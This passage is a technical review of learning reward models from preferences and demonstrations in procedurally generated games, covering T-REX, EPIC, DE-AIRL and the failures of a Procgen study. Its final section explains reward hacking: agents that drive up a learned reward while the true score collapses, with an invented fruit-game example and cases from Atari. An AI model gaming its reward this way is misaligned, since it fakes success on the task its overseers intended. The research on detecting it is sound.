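A study that uses only scripted preferences tests whether a reward model can recover a known reward from correct comparisons. A good result is encouraging, but people may judge the same clips by a different standard.

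### Preferences from AI models

Some researchers now get preferences from another AI model. Liu explains in the course notes *Reward Learning* that a model may be better at choosing between two answers than at writing the best one. The rest of the method stays the same, but the quality of the labels depends on the judging model and its instructions. For a game, the judge could be a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. An experimenter would give it frames from both segments and a description of the goal, and ask which segment is better. Generated games are convenient for checking such a judge, because the experimenter can compare its answers with scripted preferences on the same pairs, including pairs from levels with unfamiliar scenery.

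### The Bradley–Terry model

Whoever makes the comparisons, researchers usually fit the reward model with a formula that statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The reward model predicts a reward for each step of a segment. Let R̂(A) be the sum of these predictions over segment A, and R̂(B) the sum over segment B. The predicted probability that the judge prefers A is

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R̂(A) − R̂(B)))

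This is the logistic function of the difference between the two sums. Chess ratings work the same way, since the difference between two players' ratings gives each player's chance of winning.

Suppose the sums are 3 for A and 1 for B. The difference is 2, so the predicted probability that the judge prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−2) = 0.88. Training minimises a loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the judge's choice. The loss is −ln 0.88 = 0.13 if the judge preferred A and −ln 0.12 = 2.13 if the judge preferred B. In the second case, training will adjust the network to raise its predictions for B and lower those for A. For a tie, the loss is the average of the two, 1.13. The loss for a tie is lowest when the sums are equal, at ln 2 = 0.69.

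Because only the difference matters, sums of 103 and 101 would give the same probability. Adding a constant to the predicted reward of every step also leaves the probability unchanged if both segments have the same number of steps. Preferences therefore cannot determine the zero point of a reward. This affects a policy trained on the model in a game where episodes vary in length, since a constant bonus per step would reward the agent for staying alive.

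A tired person can press the wrong key on an easy pair, but the formula implies that a judge almost never errs when the difference is very large. Christiano and colleagues and Ibarz and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the judge answers at random. With this correction, the predicted probability becomes 0.9 × P + 0.05. In the example it falls from 0.88 to 0.84, and the loss if the judge preferred B falls from 2.13 to 1.85. The loss for a single label never exceeds −ln 0.05 = 3.00, so a few bad labels can't dominate the training.

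Comparisons also convey the size of a reward only indirectly. As Ibarz and colleagues point out, comparing a reward of 10 with 11 produces the same label as comparing 10 with 100. To learn the difference, the model needs other pairs that link the two amounts. In FruitBot, for example, the penalty for hitting a wrong object is larger than the reward for collecting a fruit. A pair would show this if one segment contained both events and the other contained neither, but the experimenter has to make sure that such pairs occur.

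### T-REX: labels from ranked demonstrations

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation), a method that needs far fewer judgements. The judge ranks whole demonstrations (recordings of play) from worst to best. For most of their Atari games, the researchers used 12 full-episode demonstrations, which make 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs.

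Sixty-six examples are too few to train a network on images, so T-REX cuts the demonstrations into segments. It picks two demonstrations at random, takes a segment of the same length from each, and marks the segment from the higher-ranked demonstration as better. Nobody compares the segments themselves, so the one marked better may show the worse play. In most of the Atari games, Brown and colleagues made 6,000 pairs, with segments of 50 to 100 observations, and fitted the reward model to them with the Bradley–Terry formula.

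In every Atari game except Enduro, the cuts were random except that the segment from the better demonstration could not start before the other one. Brown and colleagues found that this worked better than fully random cutting. They suggest that it avoids comparing a late part of a poor game with an early part of a good one, and encourages the model to predict more reward as the game progresses. Enduro used longer recordings with some frames left out. The description of the simulated robot experiments mentions only random pairs of segments. *trex reward model*, a version of the method in the DI-engine software library, includes the timing rule under the name "progress prior". It picks a random start for the worse demonstration's segment, then a random start for the other segment from that point onwards. If both demonstrations are equally long, the first start falls on average halfway through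 the possible range and the second three-quarters of the way through.

This rule gives the reward model a shortcut, because it can get every label right just by telling which segment began later in its episode, except in the few pairs with equal starting times. That may do little harm in an Atari game where surviving longer and scoring more go together. In a generated game where they don't, an experimenter should drop the rule or at least compare results with and without it. Makiievskyi and colleagues suspected that their Procgen models had learned this kind of shortcut, but they don't state whether their version of T-REX kept the timing rule.

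### Label noise in CoinRun

All the reward in a successful CoinRun episode comes on the last step, so an inherited label may have little to do with the segment it describes.

Suppose one demonstration reaches the coin and another fails, both last 200 steps, and the experimenter cuts a 50-step segment from each. A segment can start at any of 151 positions, and only the last position includes the step that earns the reward. With random cutting, 1 in 151 segments from the successful demonstration (0.7%) contains the reward. In the other 99.3% of pairs, both segments have a true reward of 0. A scripted comparison would label these pairs as ties, but T-REX always labels the segment from the successful demonstration as better. The timing rule moves that segment towards the end of the episode, which raises the share containing the reward to about 3.7%, but more than 96% of the labels still have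 no basis in the segments' true rewards.

Many of these labels will also look wrong to a person. The character in the successful demonstration may spend 50 steps jumping against a wall before it finds the way, while the character in the failed one crosses three obstacles neatly and dies at the fourth. Inherited labels carry some information, because players who reach the coin probably move better on average throughout the level. But a reward model trained on them may learn to recognise a strong player's movements, or the scenery of the levels where strong players appeared, without learning anything about the coin.

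Ranking causes another problem in CoinRun, because every success earns the same return and every failure earns 0. If 6 of the 12 demonstrations succeed, only 6 × 6 = 36 of the 66 pairs contain one demonstration with a higher return than the other. The DI-engine version of T-REX labels each pair by the demonstrations' order in the list, so it will label the other 30 pairs arbitrarily unless the experimenter excludes them.

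Scripted comparisons avoid false labels, but most of them are uninformative. With 25-step clips from successful episodes of 200 steps, about 1.1% of random pairs include the coin's reward, so about 6 of 500 comparisons would have a winner and the rest would be ties. Ibarz and colleagues had the same problem in *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, where rewards are rare. One remedy is to select more clips from the ends of episodes. Another is to compare complete episodes, which gives a clear winner whenever one succeeds and the other fails, but the model must then learn which of the 200 steps mattered.

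Brown and colleagues tested how T-REX copes with ranking errors and found that, in a task with a simulated hopping robot, it tolerated up to about 15% of demonstration pairs being in the wrong order. They also paid online workers to compare pairs of Atari demonstrations and took the most common of six answers for each pair. These answers agreed with the true scores in 59% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, and in five of eight games the resulting agent still outscored the best demonstration. Both tests introduced errors only in the order of whole demonstrations. Cutting the demonstrations into segments adds further noise, which was present throughout and is likely to be much worse in CoinRun than in a game that gives points every few seconds.

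An experimenter with access to the true reward can replace the inherited labels with scripted comparisons of the segments. Makiievskyi and colleagues got much better reward models on Procgen when they used the segments' true rewards. With human judges, however, this change would remove the method's main advantage, because they would have to compare thousands of segments instead of 66 pairs of demonstrations.

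### Recording play of varied quality

Both methods need good and bad play to compare. Researchers usually get it by training a policy on the true reward and saving copies, called checkpoints, as its play improves from nearly random to good. For the simulated robots, Brown and colleagues trained the policy for 500 updates, saved a checkpoint every 5 updates, and recorded one run from each. For most of the Atari games, they saved one every 50 updates.

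The best spacing between checkpoints depends on how quickly the agent learns. Brown and colleagues took checkpoints ten times as often in Seaquest because their agent learned it quickly. In Enduro the agent scored nothing for the first 3,000 updates, so they took checkpoints only after that point. In a Procgen study, evenly spaced checkpoints could produce hundreds of nearly identical recordings made after the agent has stopped improving. Choosing checkpoints by their average return would spread the recordings more evenly across skill levels.

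The order of the checkpoints can even replace the judge. In another experiment, Brown and colleagues ranked the robot demonstrations by when in training the agent had produced them, without comparing their quality. In most cases, the results were similar to those from true rankings. Ranking this way only works while the agent keeps improving, and it uses the true reward indirectly, since the agent trained on it.

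Makiievskyi and colleagues recorded 2,000 demonstrations in each of their four Procgen games, using a different level and a randomly chosen checkpoint for each demonstration. A poor player on an easy level may then outrank a good player on a hard one, so the label may reflect the level more than the play. Because the same seed always gives the same level, an experimenter can instead record several checkpoints on each level and compare only recordings from the same level, so that the background can't predict which recording is better.

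A skilled FruitBot player steers around the objects that carry penalties, so its recordings contain few collisions, and avoiding an object earns the same reward as flying through empty space. A comparison between two skilled segments therefore mostly depends on which contains more fruit, and the reward model has little chance to learn that the penalised objects are bad. Makiievskyi and colleagues considered this explanation when their models failed to predict FruitBot's penalties. They weren't satisfied with it, because they had included poor play from the start and adding more didn't help in early trials. It is still a simple precaution to count the segments that contain a penalty before fitting the model.

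### Preferences in a console game

The Procgen games are small, and there is usually one obvious thing to do in them. Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, tried preference training in *Bleeding Edge*, a three-dimensional team combat game for the Xbox One. Their agent saw only the screen image and used the buttons and joysticks of a normal controller. At the start of a match, each player has to cross a small island to one of three jump pads, which launch players onto different parts of the main island. Crossing takes a good player about ten seconds. The researchers wanted the agent to go consistently to one particular pad.

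Random play never reached a pad, so the researchers first trained a network of 103 million parameters to imitate 9,875 hours of human play. It reached one of the pads in 56% of attempts. Further training on 300 selected recordings, 100 for each pad, raised this to 89%, with successful attempts split fairly evenly among the pads. They then recorded 2,400 attempts by this agent, using 1,000 to train reward models and 1,400 to test them.

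A script produced the preferences by ranking attempts that reached the chosen pad first, those that reached another pad second, and those that reached none last. Within each group, faster attempts ranked higher. Unlike T-REX, this method scored whole attempts instead of segments, so no segment inherited a misleading label.

About 100 comparisons were enough for a reward model that took the imitation agent's internal features as input to order more than 90% of the test pairs correctly. Models that used random features did worse at every number of comparisons. The researchers estimate that a person could make 100 comparisons in less than an hour. They compared every pair in each set of recordings, so 100 comparisons required only about 15 recorded attempts.

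The choice of recordings mattered here too. After a day of training with the reward model, the agent went consistently to the left pad, but the same amount of training towards the right pad succeeded only about 40% of the time. Only 1% of the original agent's attempts that reached the right pad began at the two starting points on the right-hand side. From those points, the agent almost never did what the reward model would have rewarded. Jelley and colleagues fixed this by first training the agent to imitate the 20% of recorded attempts that the reward model scored highest.

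Every attempt took place on the same island, and the same agent produced both the training and test recordings. The experiment is good evidence that a few comparisons can pick out one behaviour from several that an agent already knows, even in a visually rich game. It did not test whether the reward model would recognise the right pad on an island with a different layout.

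## Fitting the reward model and checking it on unseen levels

Once the experimenter has preferences, fitting a reward model is routine. The experimenter sets aside some recordings for testing, cuts the rest into segments, and trains the network on pairs of segments with the Bradley–Terry formula. The split has to come before the cutting, and all recordings of a level should go on the same side. Segments of one recording share a layout, a background and often some frames, so if they end up on both sides, the test score will partly measure memory. Finding out whether the fitted model correctly scores play on new levels is much harder. The closest thing to a direct test in Procgen is the unfinished study from the 2020 AI Safety Camp.

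### The AI Safety Camp study

Makiievskyi and colleagues played the Procgen games themselves and picked four that differed in gameplay and rewards: CoinRun, FruitBot, BigFish and StarPilot, a side-scrolling shooter. For each game, they split 2,000 demonstrations, each from a different level, into 1,500 for training and 500 for testing, so every test demonstration came from a level not used to train the reward model. They then adapted the published T-REX code.

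The main experiment varied the number of demonstrations. The team drew 9, 12, 15, 20, 50, 100, 200, 500 or 1,000 demonstrations at random from the training set and repeated each size with five random seeds, giving 45 reward models per game. They expected models trained on few demonstrations to overfit and models trained on many to do better.

All the reward models learned something, but the results disappointed the team. Accuracy, the share of pairs a model ordered correctly, was decent, but the correlations between predicted and true reward were erratic and sometimes strongly negative. A few exploratory attempts to train new policies on the learned rewards went very badly.

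The write-up is a draft that has not been peer reviewed. It has placeholders instead of plots, several paragraphs end in notes about work still to do, and the text gives no figures for accuracy or correlation, so it doesn't show whether more demonstrations helped. The description of the team's code repository, lzil/procedural-generalization, mentions two reward-learning architectures, but the write-up reports experiments only with T-REX. The study is useful mainly for the faults it uncovered, because readers can check the reasoning about them without the missing numbers.

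### How a useless reward passes

The team measured accuracy as the share of segment pairs in which the model gave the higher score to the segment from the demonstration with the higher return. T-REX trains on the same labels, which each segment inherits from its demonstration. High accuracy on new levels therefore shows that the model can predict which segment came from the higher-return demonstration, but not that it recognises good play within the segment.

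A small example shows how much these can differ. In a game where better players survive longer, three recordings of 100, 200 and 300 steps might earn 2, 6 and 10 points. A reward model could ignore the play and use elapsed time as the reward, giving 1 on the first step, 2 on the second, and so on.

| Recording | Steps | True return | Total elapsed-time reward | Total true reward minus 0.1 per step |
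|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100 | 2 | 5,050 | −8 |
| Medium | 200 | 6 | 20,100 | −14 |
| Strong | 300 | 10 | 45,150 | −20 |

If an experimenter cuts a 50-step segment at random from the weak recording and another from the strong one, the weak segment can start anywhere from step 0 to step 50, and the strong one anywhere from step 0 to step 250. The strong segment starts later in 225 of 251 cases on average, so a reward based only on elapsed time ranks about 90% of these pairs correctly. The figure is 83% for weak against medium and 70% for medium against strong. Overall, this reward reaches 81% accuracy without containing any information about the play. If the experimenter also keeps T-REX's timing rule, under which the better recording's segment never starts earlier, accuracy rises above 99%.

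Correlation over whole recordings doesn't reveal the fault either. The Pearson correlation measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. It is 0.99 between the elapsed-time totals and the true returns. The Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the numbers, is exactly 1.

Yet an agent trained on this reward in CoinRun would have an incentive to avoid the coin, because taking it ends the level. Ignoring discounting, the agent would receive a total reward of 20,100 if it finished in 200 steps and 500,500 if it stood somewhere safe until the limit of 1,000 steps.

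Comparing segments that start at the same time in their episodes fixes this. Elapsed time is then always tied, so its accuracy as a predictor falls to chance, while a sound reward model keeps most of its advantage. Experimenters should also measure accuracy against the true reward of the segments themselves, and can leave out pairs whose true rewards are tied. They can report pairs that contain a penalty separately, because a model that fails on rare penalties can still score well on average.

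### Decent accuracy with negative correlation

The last column of the table, which shows the true reward with 0.1 subtracted at every step, may explain the strangest result in the study. The subtraction doesn't change how segments of equal length compare, so this reward has perfect accuracy on pairs whose true rewards differ. But whole recordings vary in length, and longer ones lose more. Their totals fall from −8 to −20 as the true return rises from 2 to 10, and both correlations are exactly −1.

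This explanation follows from the training formula, which leaves the zero point of the reward undetermined, though Makiievskyi and colleagues don't propose it. The zero point a network learns may depend on its random starting weights, so the correlation could vary from strongly positive to strongly negative between seeds. Early on, the team tried taking the absolute value of the predicted reward, which removed some of the very negative correlations, but they dropped this step because they saw little justification for it. If they applied it at each time step, it would have made every prediction positive, so longer recordings would have tended to get higher totals.

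An experimenter can separate a wrong constant from a wrong judgement by correlating average reward per step as well as totals, or by comparing recordings of the same length. A wrong constant is still a fault in a game where episodes can end early. Under the reward in the last column, the weak recording scores highest of the three, and an agent could get a higher total by dying quickly.

Correlating predicted and true reward step by step can be misleading in a game like CoinRun, where most steps have a true reward of 0. A model that gives a little reward for each obstacle the character clears will have a low correlation with the coin reward, even if an agent trained on it learns to reach the coin.

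### What the plots revealed

The team plotted the predicted reward over the course of individual demonstrations and found the main fault, which was that the models tended to rate later moments higher. They call the pattern a "U" shape, which fits a running total that falls while the early predictions are negative and rises once they become positive.

A plot of this kind is the easiest check to run, and it exposes errors that are not visible in a single number. But someone has to judge it by eye, and it covers only the recordings that person looks at. A rising curve is also ambiguous, because a correct reward model would produce one too in a game where a good player earns more as the episode goes on. The curve is suspicious if it also rises in recordings whose true reward stays flat.

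Letting the character stand still for 100 steps partway through a recording would help to show whether the predicted reward depends on elapsed time or on progress. If the predicted reward keeps climbing during the pause, the model is using some signal of elapsed time. If it levels off, the model is more likely responding to how far the character has got.

### Testing the explanations

The team's main hypothesis was that a network could tell early from late on an unseen level by using the background, because Procgen draws on a fixed set of background images. This is plausible in that a split by levels does not split the backgrounds, so a model may have seen every test background in training. A background that stays the same for the whole episode can identify a level, but it can reveal the time only if a different part of the image comes into view as the camera moves.

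The games also contain more obvious signs of progress. CoinRun's levels always run from left to right, and in BigFish the player's fish grows as it eats. A network could use either to estimate roughly how much time has passed, without relying on the background. The team listed removing the backgrounds among the steps they had tried or planned, but they report no result. A U shape that persisted on plain backgrounds would rule out their hypothesis. Holding back some of the background images for testing would be a less drastic way to check the same thing.

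With only 9 or 12 demonstrations, each from its own level, a network could also learn the ranking simply by recognising the levels from their backgrounds and ignoring the play. That would produce poor accuracy on new levels, so it can't explain the accuracy the team found.

Another hypothesis was that reward models can't work on generated levels. To test it, the researchers made Procgen present its levels in a fixed order, as an Atari game does, and planned to compare this with the usual setup. They had no solid results when they wrote the report.

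The one experiment that produced a result used true segment rewards, which gave much better reward models. The network did better on the same kind of images once the labels were accurate, which suggests that label noise caused much of the trouble and counts against the idea that the network cannot score generated levels. The plots that would show the size of the improvement are missing.

Even then, the reward model missed penalties in FruitBot. Its predicted total rose when the agent collected fruit but did not fall when the agent hit a wrong object. Adding more poor play to the recordings had not fixed this.

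The undetermined zero point may have contributed here too. If a model correctly scores collisions below empty space but all its predictions are too high by the same amount, a collision can appear in the running total as a pause or a slower rise. The right test compares predicted reward at collisions with predicted reward in empty space, rather than with zero. If the two are equal, the model hasn't learned the penalty. The write-up doesn't report this comparison.

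The researchers acknowledge that a programming error could also explain some of the results. They had rewritten the core of T-REX to work with Procgen. The improvement with true segment rewards makes a gross error in the network or the image processing less likely, because the same program could learn from better labels. There could still be a mistake in how the program ranked demonstrations or divided them into segments, since the new labels bypassed that part, or an error that affects only negative rewards. The standard way to find such errors is to run the new code on a game where the published method works. The team planned to do this with Atari but had not finished.

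By the end they doubted T-REX itself. When they reread the paper by Brown and colleagues, they saw little evidence that its agents had learned more than to survive longer, which in those games goes together with a higher score. They proposed returning to the older method of Christiano and colleagues, where the judge compares the segments directly. Their own result with true segment rewards supports that choice, but they did not report an experiment with that method.

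### EPIC: comparing two rewards directly

The team also spent a few days trying to use a more principled measure but couldn't get it to work with their program. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proposed it as an alternative to the usual test, which is to train a policy on the learned reward and watch what it does. A good reward can fail that test because the training went wrong, and a bad one can pass. Suppose the user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, C second and B last. The agent will look perfect as long as it can choose A, but if A is out of reach, as it may be in a new level of a generated game, the agent will choose C over B.

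Their measure is the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC, distance. It ignores differences between rewards that cannot change which policy is best. Multiplying a reward by a positive number is one such difference. Another is potential shaping, which adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ gives every state a number. In CoinRun, Φ could be the character's distance from the left wall. A step to the right would then earn a little and a step back would cost about as much. Over a long episode, the discounted additions cancel until only −Φ of the starting state remains, which the agent can't influence.

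EPIC first converts each reward R into a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here a is the action taken, S and S′ are states drawn independently at random, A is a random action, and E is the average over these draws. To see why shaping disappears, let m be the average of Φ. Shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the first term. It adds γ²m − γΦ(s′), −γm + Φ(s), and −γ²m + γm to the three averaged terms, in that order. These four additions sum to zero.

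EPIC then computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a sample of transitions, called the coverage distribution. The distance is

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

It is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

The elapsed-time reward does badly on this measure. If the sample is the 200 steps of a successful CoinRun episode and the state includes the step count, the elapsed-time and coin rewards both depend only on the state the agent reaches, so the conversion just subtracts a constant from each. The correlation between the step number and a reward that arrives only on the last step is 0.12. This gives an EPIC distance of 0.66, which is almost as large as the distance between the coin reward and an unrelated reward.

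The reward with 0.1 subtracted per step, however, has an EPIC distance of 0 from the true reward. The theory assumes that episodes never end, in which case subtracting a constant doesn't affect the best policy. But a constant can change the best policy in a game that ends when the character dies, so an experimenter who uses EPIC there has to check for one separately.

Gleave and colleagues proved that a small distance limits the damage. If an agent follows the best policy for the learned reward, its regret under the true reward is at most

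16 K ‖R‖₂ D / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖₂ measures the overall size of the true reward. K has to be large enough that K times the frequency of each transition in the sample is at least its frequency under either reward's best policy. With the usual γ of 0.999, the factor 16 / (1 − γ) is already 16,000, so the guarantee means little unless the distance is tiny. And if the sample leaves out transitions that those policies make, no K is large enough. A distance computed on training levels therefore gives no guarantee for unseen ones. A large distance doesn't prove that a policy will do badly, either. In a game where the next state is random whatever the agent does, every policy earns the same on average and the choice of reward is irrelevant.

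EPIC has a further problem with learned rewards. It draws S and S′ independently, so the reward model has to score transitions that can't happen, such as a jump from the start of one level to the end of another. Its training data contained nothing similar, so these scores are close to arbitrary. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) raise this problem in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* and propose an alternative, DARD, which uses a model of the environment to draw next states that could plausibly follow. In simulated tasks with several moving agents and with a robot arm, DARD predicted the performance of trained policies much better than EPIC did. In a generated game, the game program could supply the next states. A reward model that takes a single image as input avoids the problem because it scores no transitions, but one that takes several consecutive frames does not.

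*STARC* (2023) later proved that no distance built like EPIC is sound. When a sound distance is small, replacing one reward with the other is guaranteed to lose only a small share of the difference between the best and worst possible return. EPIC's bound instead depends on the size of the reward, which can be large even when all policies earn nearly the same return. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses samples that contain few of the possible transitions. Such samples are unavoidable in a game with billions of levels.

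In a Procgen study, EPIC is therefore useful alongside accuracy but does not replace it. None of the measures shows by itself that a reward will train a good policy. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues found that some learned rewards failed to train a new policy from scratch. This failure may not show in the performance of the policy trained alongside the reward.

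### Inverse reinforcement learning in generated levels

*Demonstration-Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (Sestini, Kuhnle and Bagdanov, 2020) reported much better results than the AI Safety Camp project of the same year, using demonstrations instead of preferences. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from an expert's demonstrations and assumes that the expert behaves almost optimally. The researchers believed they were the first to apply it to generated levels.

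They started from an existing method called adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, or AIRL, which trains two networks in turn. A policy plays the game, and a discriminator estimates whether each step came from the expert or from the policy:

D(s, a) = e^f / (e^f + π(a|s))

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and f is the network's output. Training raises f on the expert's steps and lowers it on the policy's. The policy receives more reward for steps that look like the expert's, so as it learns to imitate the expert, the discriminator has to find finer differences. The output is f = r(s) + γφ(s′) − φ(s), where r(s) is the reward the researchers want to keep and the rest has the form of potential shaping. Separating the two is meant to give a reward that still works when the layout changes.

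When levels are procedurally generated, the discriminator can learn to tell the expert from the policy by the levels they play on rather than by how they play. The paper gives the example of a game whose levels contain 1 to 10 objects and 1 to 6 enemies, which makes 60 combinations. If the expert demonstrated three of them and the policy plays on others, the discriminator can recognise the expert from the number of objects and enemies alone.

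The researchers solved this by training on fewer levels. They drew a small set of seed levels, recorded one demonstration on each, and let the policy play only on those same levels. The discriminator then can't use the level to distinguish the demonstrator from the policy, so it has to use their behaviour. Afterwards the researchers froze the reward and used it to train a new agent on the full generator. They also stabilised training by standardising the reward, updating the policy several times for each update of the discriminator, and showing the discriminator play from earlier versions of the policy.

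They tested this method, DE-AIRL, on four short tasks. One was a MiniGrid task with two or three connected rooms, and the other three came from DeepCrawl, a dungeon game on a 10×10 grid. The expert was an agent trained on the true reward. For comparison, they also trained policies with GAIL, which imitates the expert without producing a reusable reward. The results are average true returns over 100 episodes on levels from the full generator.

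| Task | True reward | Seed levels | DE-AIRL | GAIL, same number of levels | GAIL, 100 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRoom | +1 for each step at the goal | 40 | 12.19 | 9.00 | 9.21 |
| Potions | +1 for a red potion, −0.5 for any other item | 20 | 3.78 | 1.71 | 2.38 |
| Maze | +10 for each step near the goal | 20 | 141.87 | 33.77 | 66.00 |
| Ranged Attack | +1 for each ranged attack | 20 | 2.30 | 1.01 | 1.11 |

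The agents trained on the learned reward performed nearly as well as the expert in all four tasks, and 10 demonstrations were enough in Ranged Attack. Ordinary AIRL, applied directly to the full generator, failed with 100 demonstrations, but with 1,000 it performed nearly as well as the expert in every task except Ranged Attack. The comparison with GAIL is less informative, because DE-AIRL's agent could practise on the full generator and GAIL's policy could not.

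Whether the learned reward generalised depended on the number of seed levels. In MultiRoom, a reward learned from 30 levels produced a good policy on those levels but failed on the full generator, while a reward learned from 40 levels worked on the full generator. The researchers couldn't tell in advance how many levels a task would need, and someone without access to the true reward would find it hard to notice that 30 were too few.

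This is good evidence that a learned reward can work on unseen levels, since the new agent trained on levels the reward model had never scored. The evidence is indirect because the researchers measured the agent's return and did not compare predicted with true reward on individual recordings. They also chose most of their settings after many preliminary experiments.

Several features made the task easier than the one Makiievskyi and colleagues attempted. The reward model received a map with a code for the contents of each tile and no distracting scenery. Episodes lasted at most 20 or 30 steps. The researchers also extended every episode to a fixed length by repeating the last step, so that the end of an episode gave no information. With a fixed length, a constant error in the learned reward also adds the same amount to every episode, and an agent rewarded for elapsed time can't gain by stalling.

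The Potions task is the closest equivalent to FruitBot, since it has both rewards and penalties. The learned reward evidently captured the penalties well enough for an agent to play almost as well as the expert. One likely reason is that the method generates its own bad examples. When the policy picks up an item the expert would have avoided, the discriminator can learn to give that move a lower score. T-REX can only learn from mistakes that are in the recordings.

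### Later work

*Analysis Of T-REX Inverse Reinforcement Learning When Provided Natural Data* (2024), a small project in a student journal, applied T-REX to three MiniGrid tasks with 4 to 10 demonstrations. It counted how often the agent reached the goal, which again depends on both the policy and the reward, so it does not test the reward model directly.

*Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) used Procgen games, including CoinRun, Maze and Ninja. For each game, the researchers collected a million steps of random, medium and expert play on 200 levels. They used this data to train a world model, which is a network that predicts what the game will show next, and a second network that predicts the reward. They froze both networks, trained an agent entirely on play simulated by them, and tested it on levels outside the original 200.

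An agent doesn't need a reward once its training is over, so its success on new levels doesn't show that the reward predictor would have scored them correctly. An experimenter could check this with little extra work by running the frozen predictor on recorded play from the unseen levels and comparing its output, step by step, with the game's reward.

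## Training a policy on the learned reward and detecting reward hacking

An experimenter can train a policy on a learned reward model with the same algorithm that would otherwise use the game's own reward. After each action, the reward model scores what is on the screen, and the algorithm receives that score instead of the game's true reward. The program still records the true reward, so the experimenter can compare the predicted return, which the policy learns to increase, with the true return over the course of training. In reward hacking, the predicted return is high or rising while the true return is poor.

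### The training loop

In the Atari experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, training ran for 500 rounds of 100,000 steps each. During a round, the reward model stayed fixed while the policy trained on it. The program then picked random clips from that round's play, the judge compared them, and the reward model trained on all the comparisons collected so far. Human judges labelled new clips about every six hours, or once every 12 rounds.

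Preferences don't determine the scale of a reward, but reinforcement learning algorithms are sensitive to it. Ibarz and colleagues regularly rescaled the predicted rewards to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Shifting the mean was harmless because they had hidden the ends of episodes, which turned each game into one continuous episode. Procgen episodes vary in length, so an experimenter has to choose the shift deliberately or extend all episodes to the same length.

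A changing reward model also makes old scores obsolete, which matters for algorithms that learn repeatedly from stored play. *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual solution of rescoring all the stored play whenever the reward model changes. PPO avoids the problem because it discards its recorded play after each update.

### Why training finds the reward model's errors

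A reward model's accuracy is an average over the recorded play, but training the policy changes which play occurs. If the model overrates a behaviour, the policy learns to do it more often because it earns more predicted reward. The behaviour can soon fill most of the episode, even if it was rare or absent in the preference data, so the model's many correct predictions do not dilute the error. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) traces the problem to estimating an objective from data and then optimising it.

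The best-known measurements come from language models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained policies on imperfect copies of it. They measured how far each policy had moved from its starting point using KL divergence, which quantifies the difference between two probability distributions. According to the summary in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold reward first rose in proportion to the square root of this divergence, then declined.

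### An invented example

The following numbers are invented. In a simple fruit-collecting game, each fruit earns 1 point and each wrong object loses 2 points. The reward model also gives 1 point for each fruit, but it mistakenly gives 0.5 points for each wrong object. The table shows how six checkpoints play on average.

| Training steps | Fruit | Wrong objects | Predicted return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
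| 0 | 4 | 4 | 6 | −4 |
| 5 million | 10 | 3 | 11.5 | 4 |
| 10 million | 15 | 2 | 16 | 11 |
| 15 million | 17 | 5 | 19.5 | 7 |
| 20 million | 18 | 9 | 22.5 | 0 |
| 25 million | 18 | 13 | 24.5 | −8 |

The reward model works well at first because steering towards fruit takes the agent away from other objects. Once the agent collects nearly all the fruit within reach, it can increase the predicted return only by also hitting the wrong objects.

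The last checkpoint has the highest predicted return, but its true return of −8 is worse than that of the untrained policy. The true return peaks at 10 million steps. Outside a game, nobody has the true return to choose a checkpoint by, so a fair study reports the true return of the checkpoint with the highest predicted return. It can list the peak true return separately, as the result of stopping training at the best possible time.

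A test on recorded segments could easily miss this error. The reward model correctly ranks a segment with three fruit (reward 3) above a segment with one fruit and two wrong objects (reward 2). It fails when the fruit counts are close, such as when both segments contain two fruit and one also contains a wrong object.

### Frozen and updated reward models

Ibarz and colleagues compared training on a frozen reward model with their usual method, in which the reward model keeps learning from new comparisons. For each of nine Atari games, they took the reward model from their most successful run, froze it, and trained a new agent on it for 50 million steps. A fully trained reward model should make the task easier, but the new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model kept updating. It did much worse in *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, where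 the predicted return rose sharply while the true score collapsed.

Timing errors were part of the cause. The reward models matched the true reward better over 1,000 steps than over 25. If a model gives reward slightly too early, for example, an agent can collect it by repeatedly approaching an event without completing it.

When the reward model was updated, the researchers saw only temporary drops in true score while predicted return rose, mostly when the labels contained errors. Their explanation is that once the agent exploits a fault often enough, clips of it appear among the new comparisons and the judge marks them as worse. The experiment doesn't fully isolate this effect, because the agent trained on the frozen model also had to start from scratch.

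Updating the reward model cannot correct a fault in the judge's own standard. In *Pong* and *Breakout*, the human judges cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes gain by dropping the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. Updated models also did not always come close to the true reward. In the underwater shooting game *Seaquest*, the agent never learned to resurface, because the extra time for shooting enemies outweighed the small penalty for the end of a game. It averaged about 500 points, compared with 12,400 for a similar agent trained on the true reward.

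### Training a new policy from scratch

McKinney and colleagues used the second part of that experiment as a separate test. They trained a policy and a reward model together, using scripted preferences. Then they froze the reward model, trained a new policy on it from random starting weights, and measured the new policy's true return. If only the first policy does well, the reward model may have been useful only for the way that policy happened to learn, without capturing the task.

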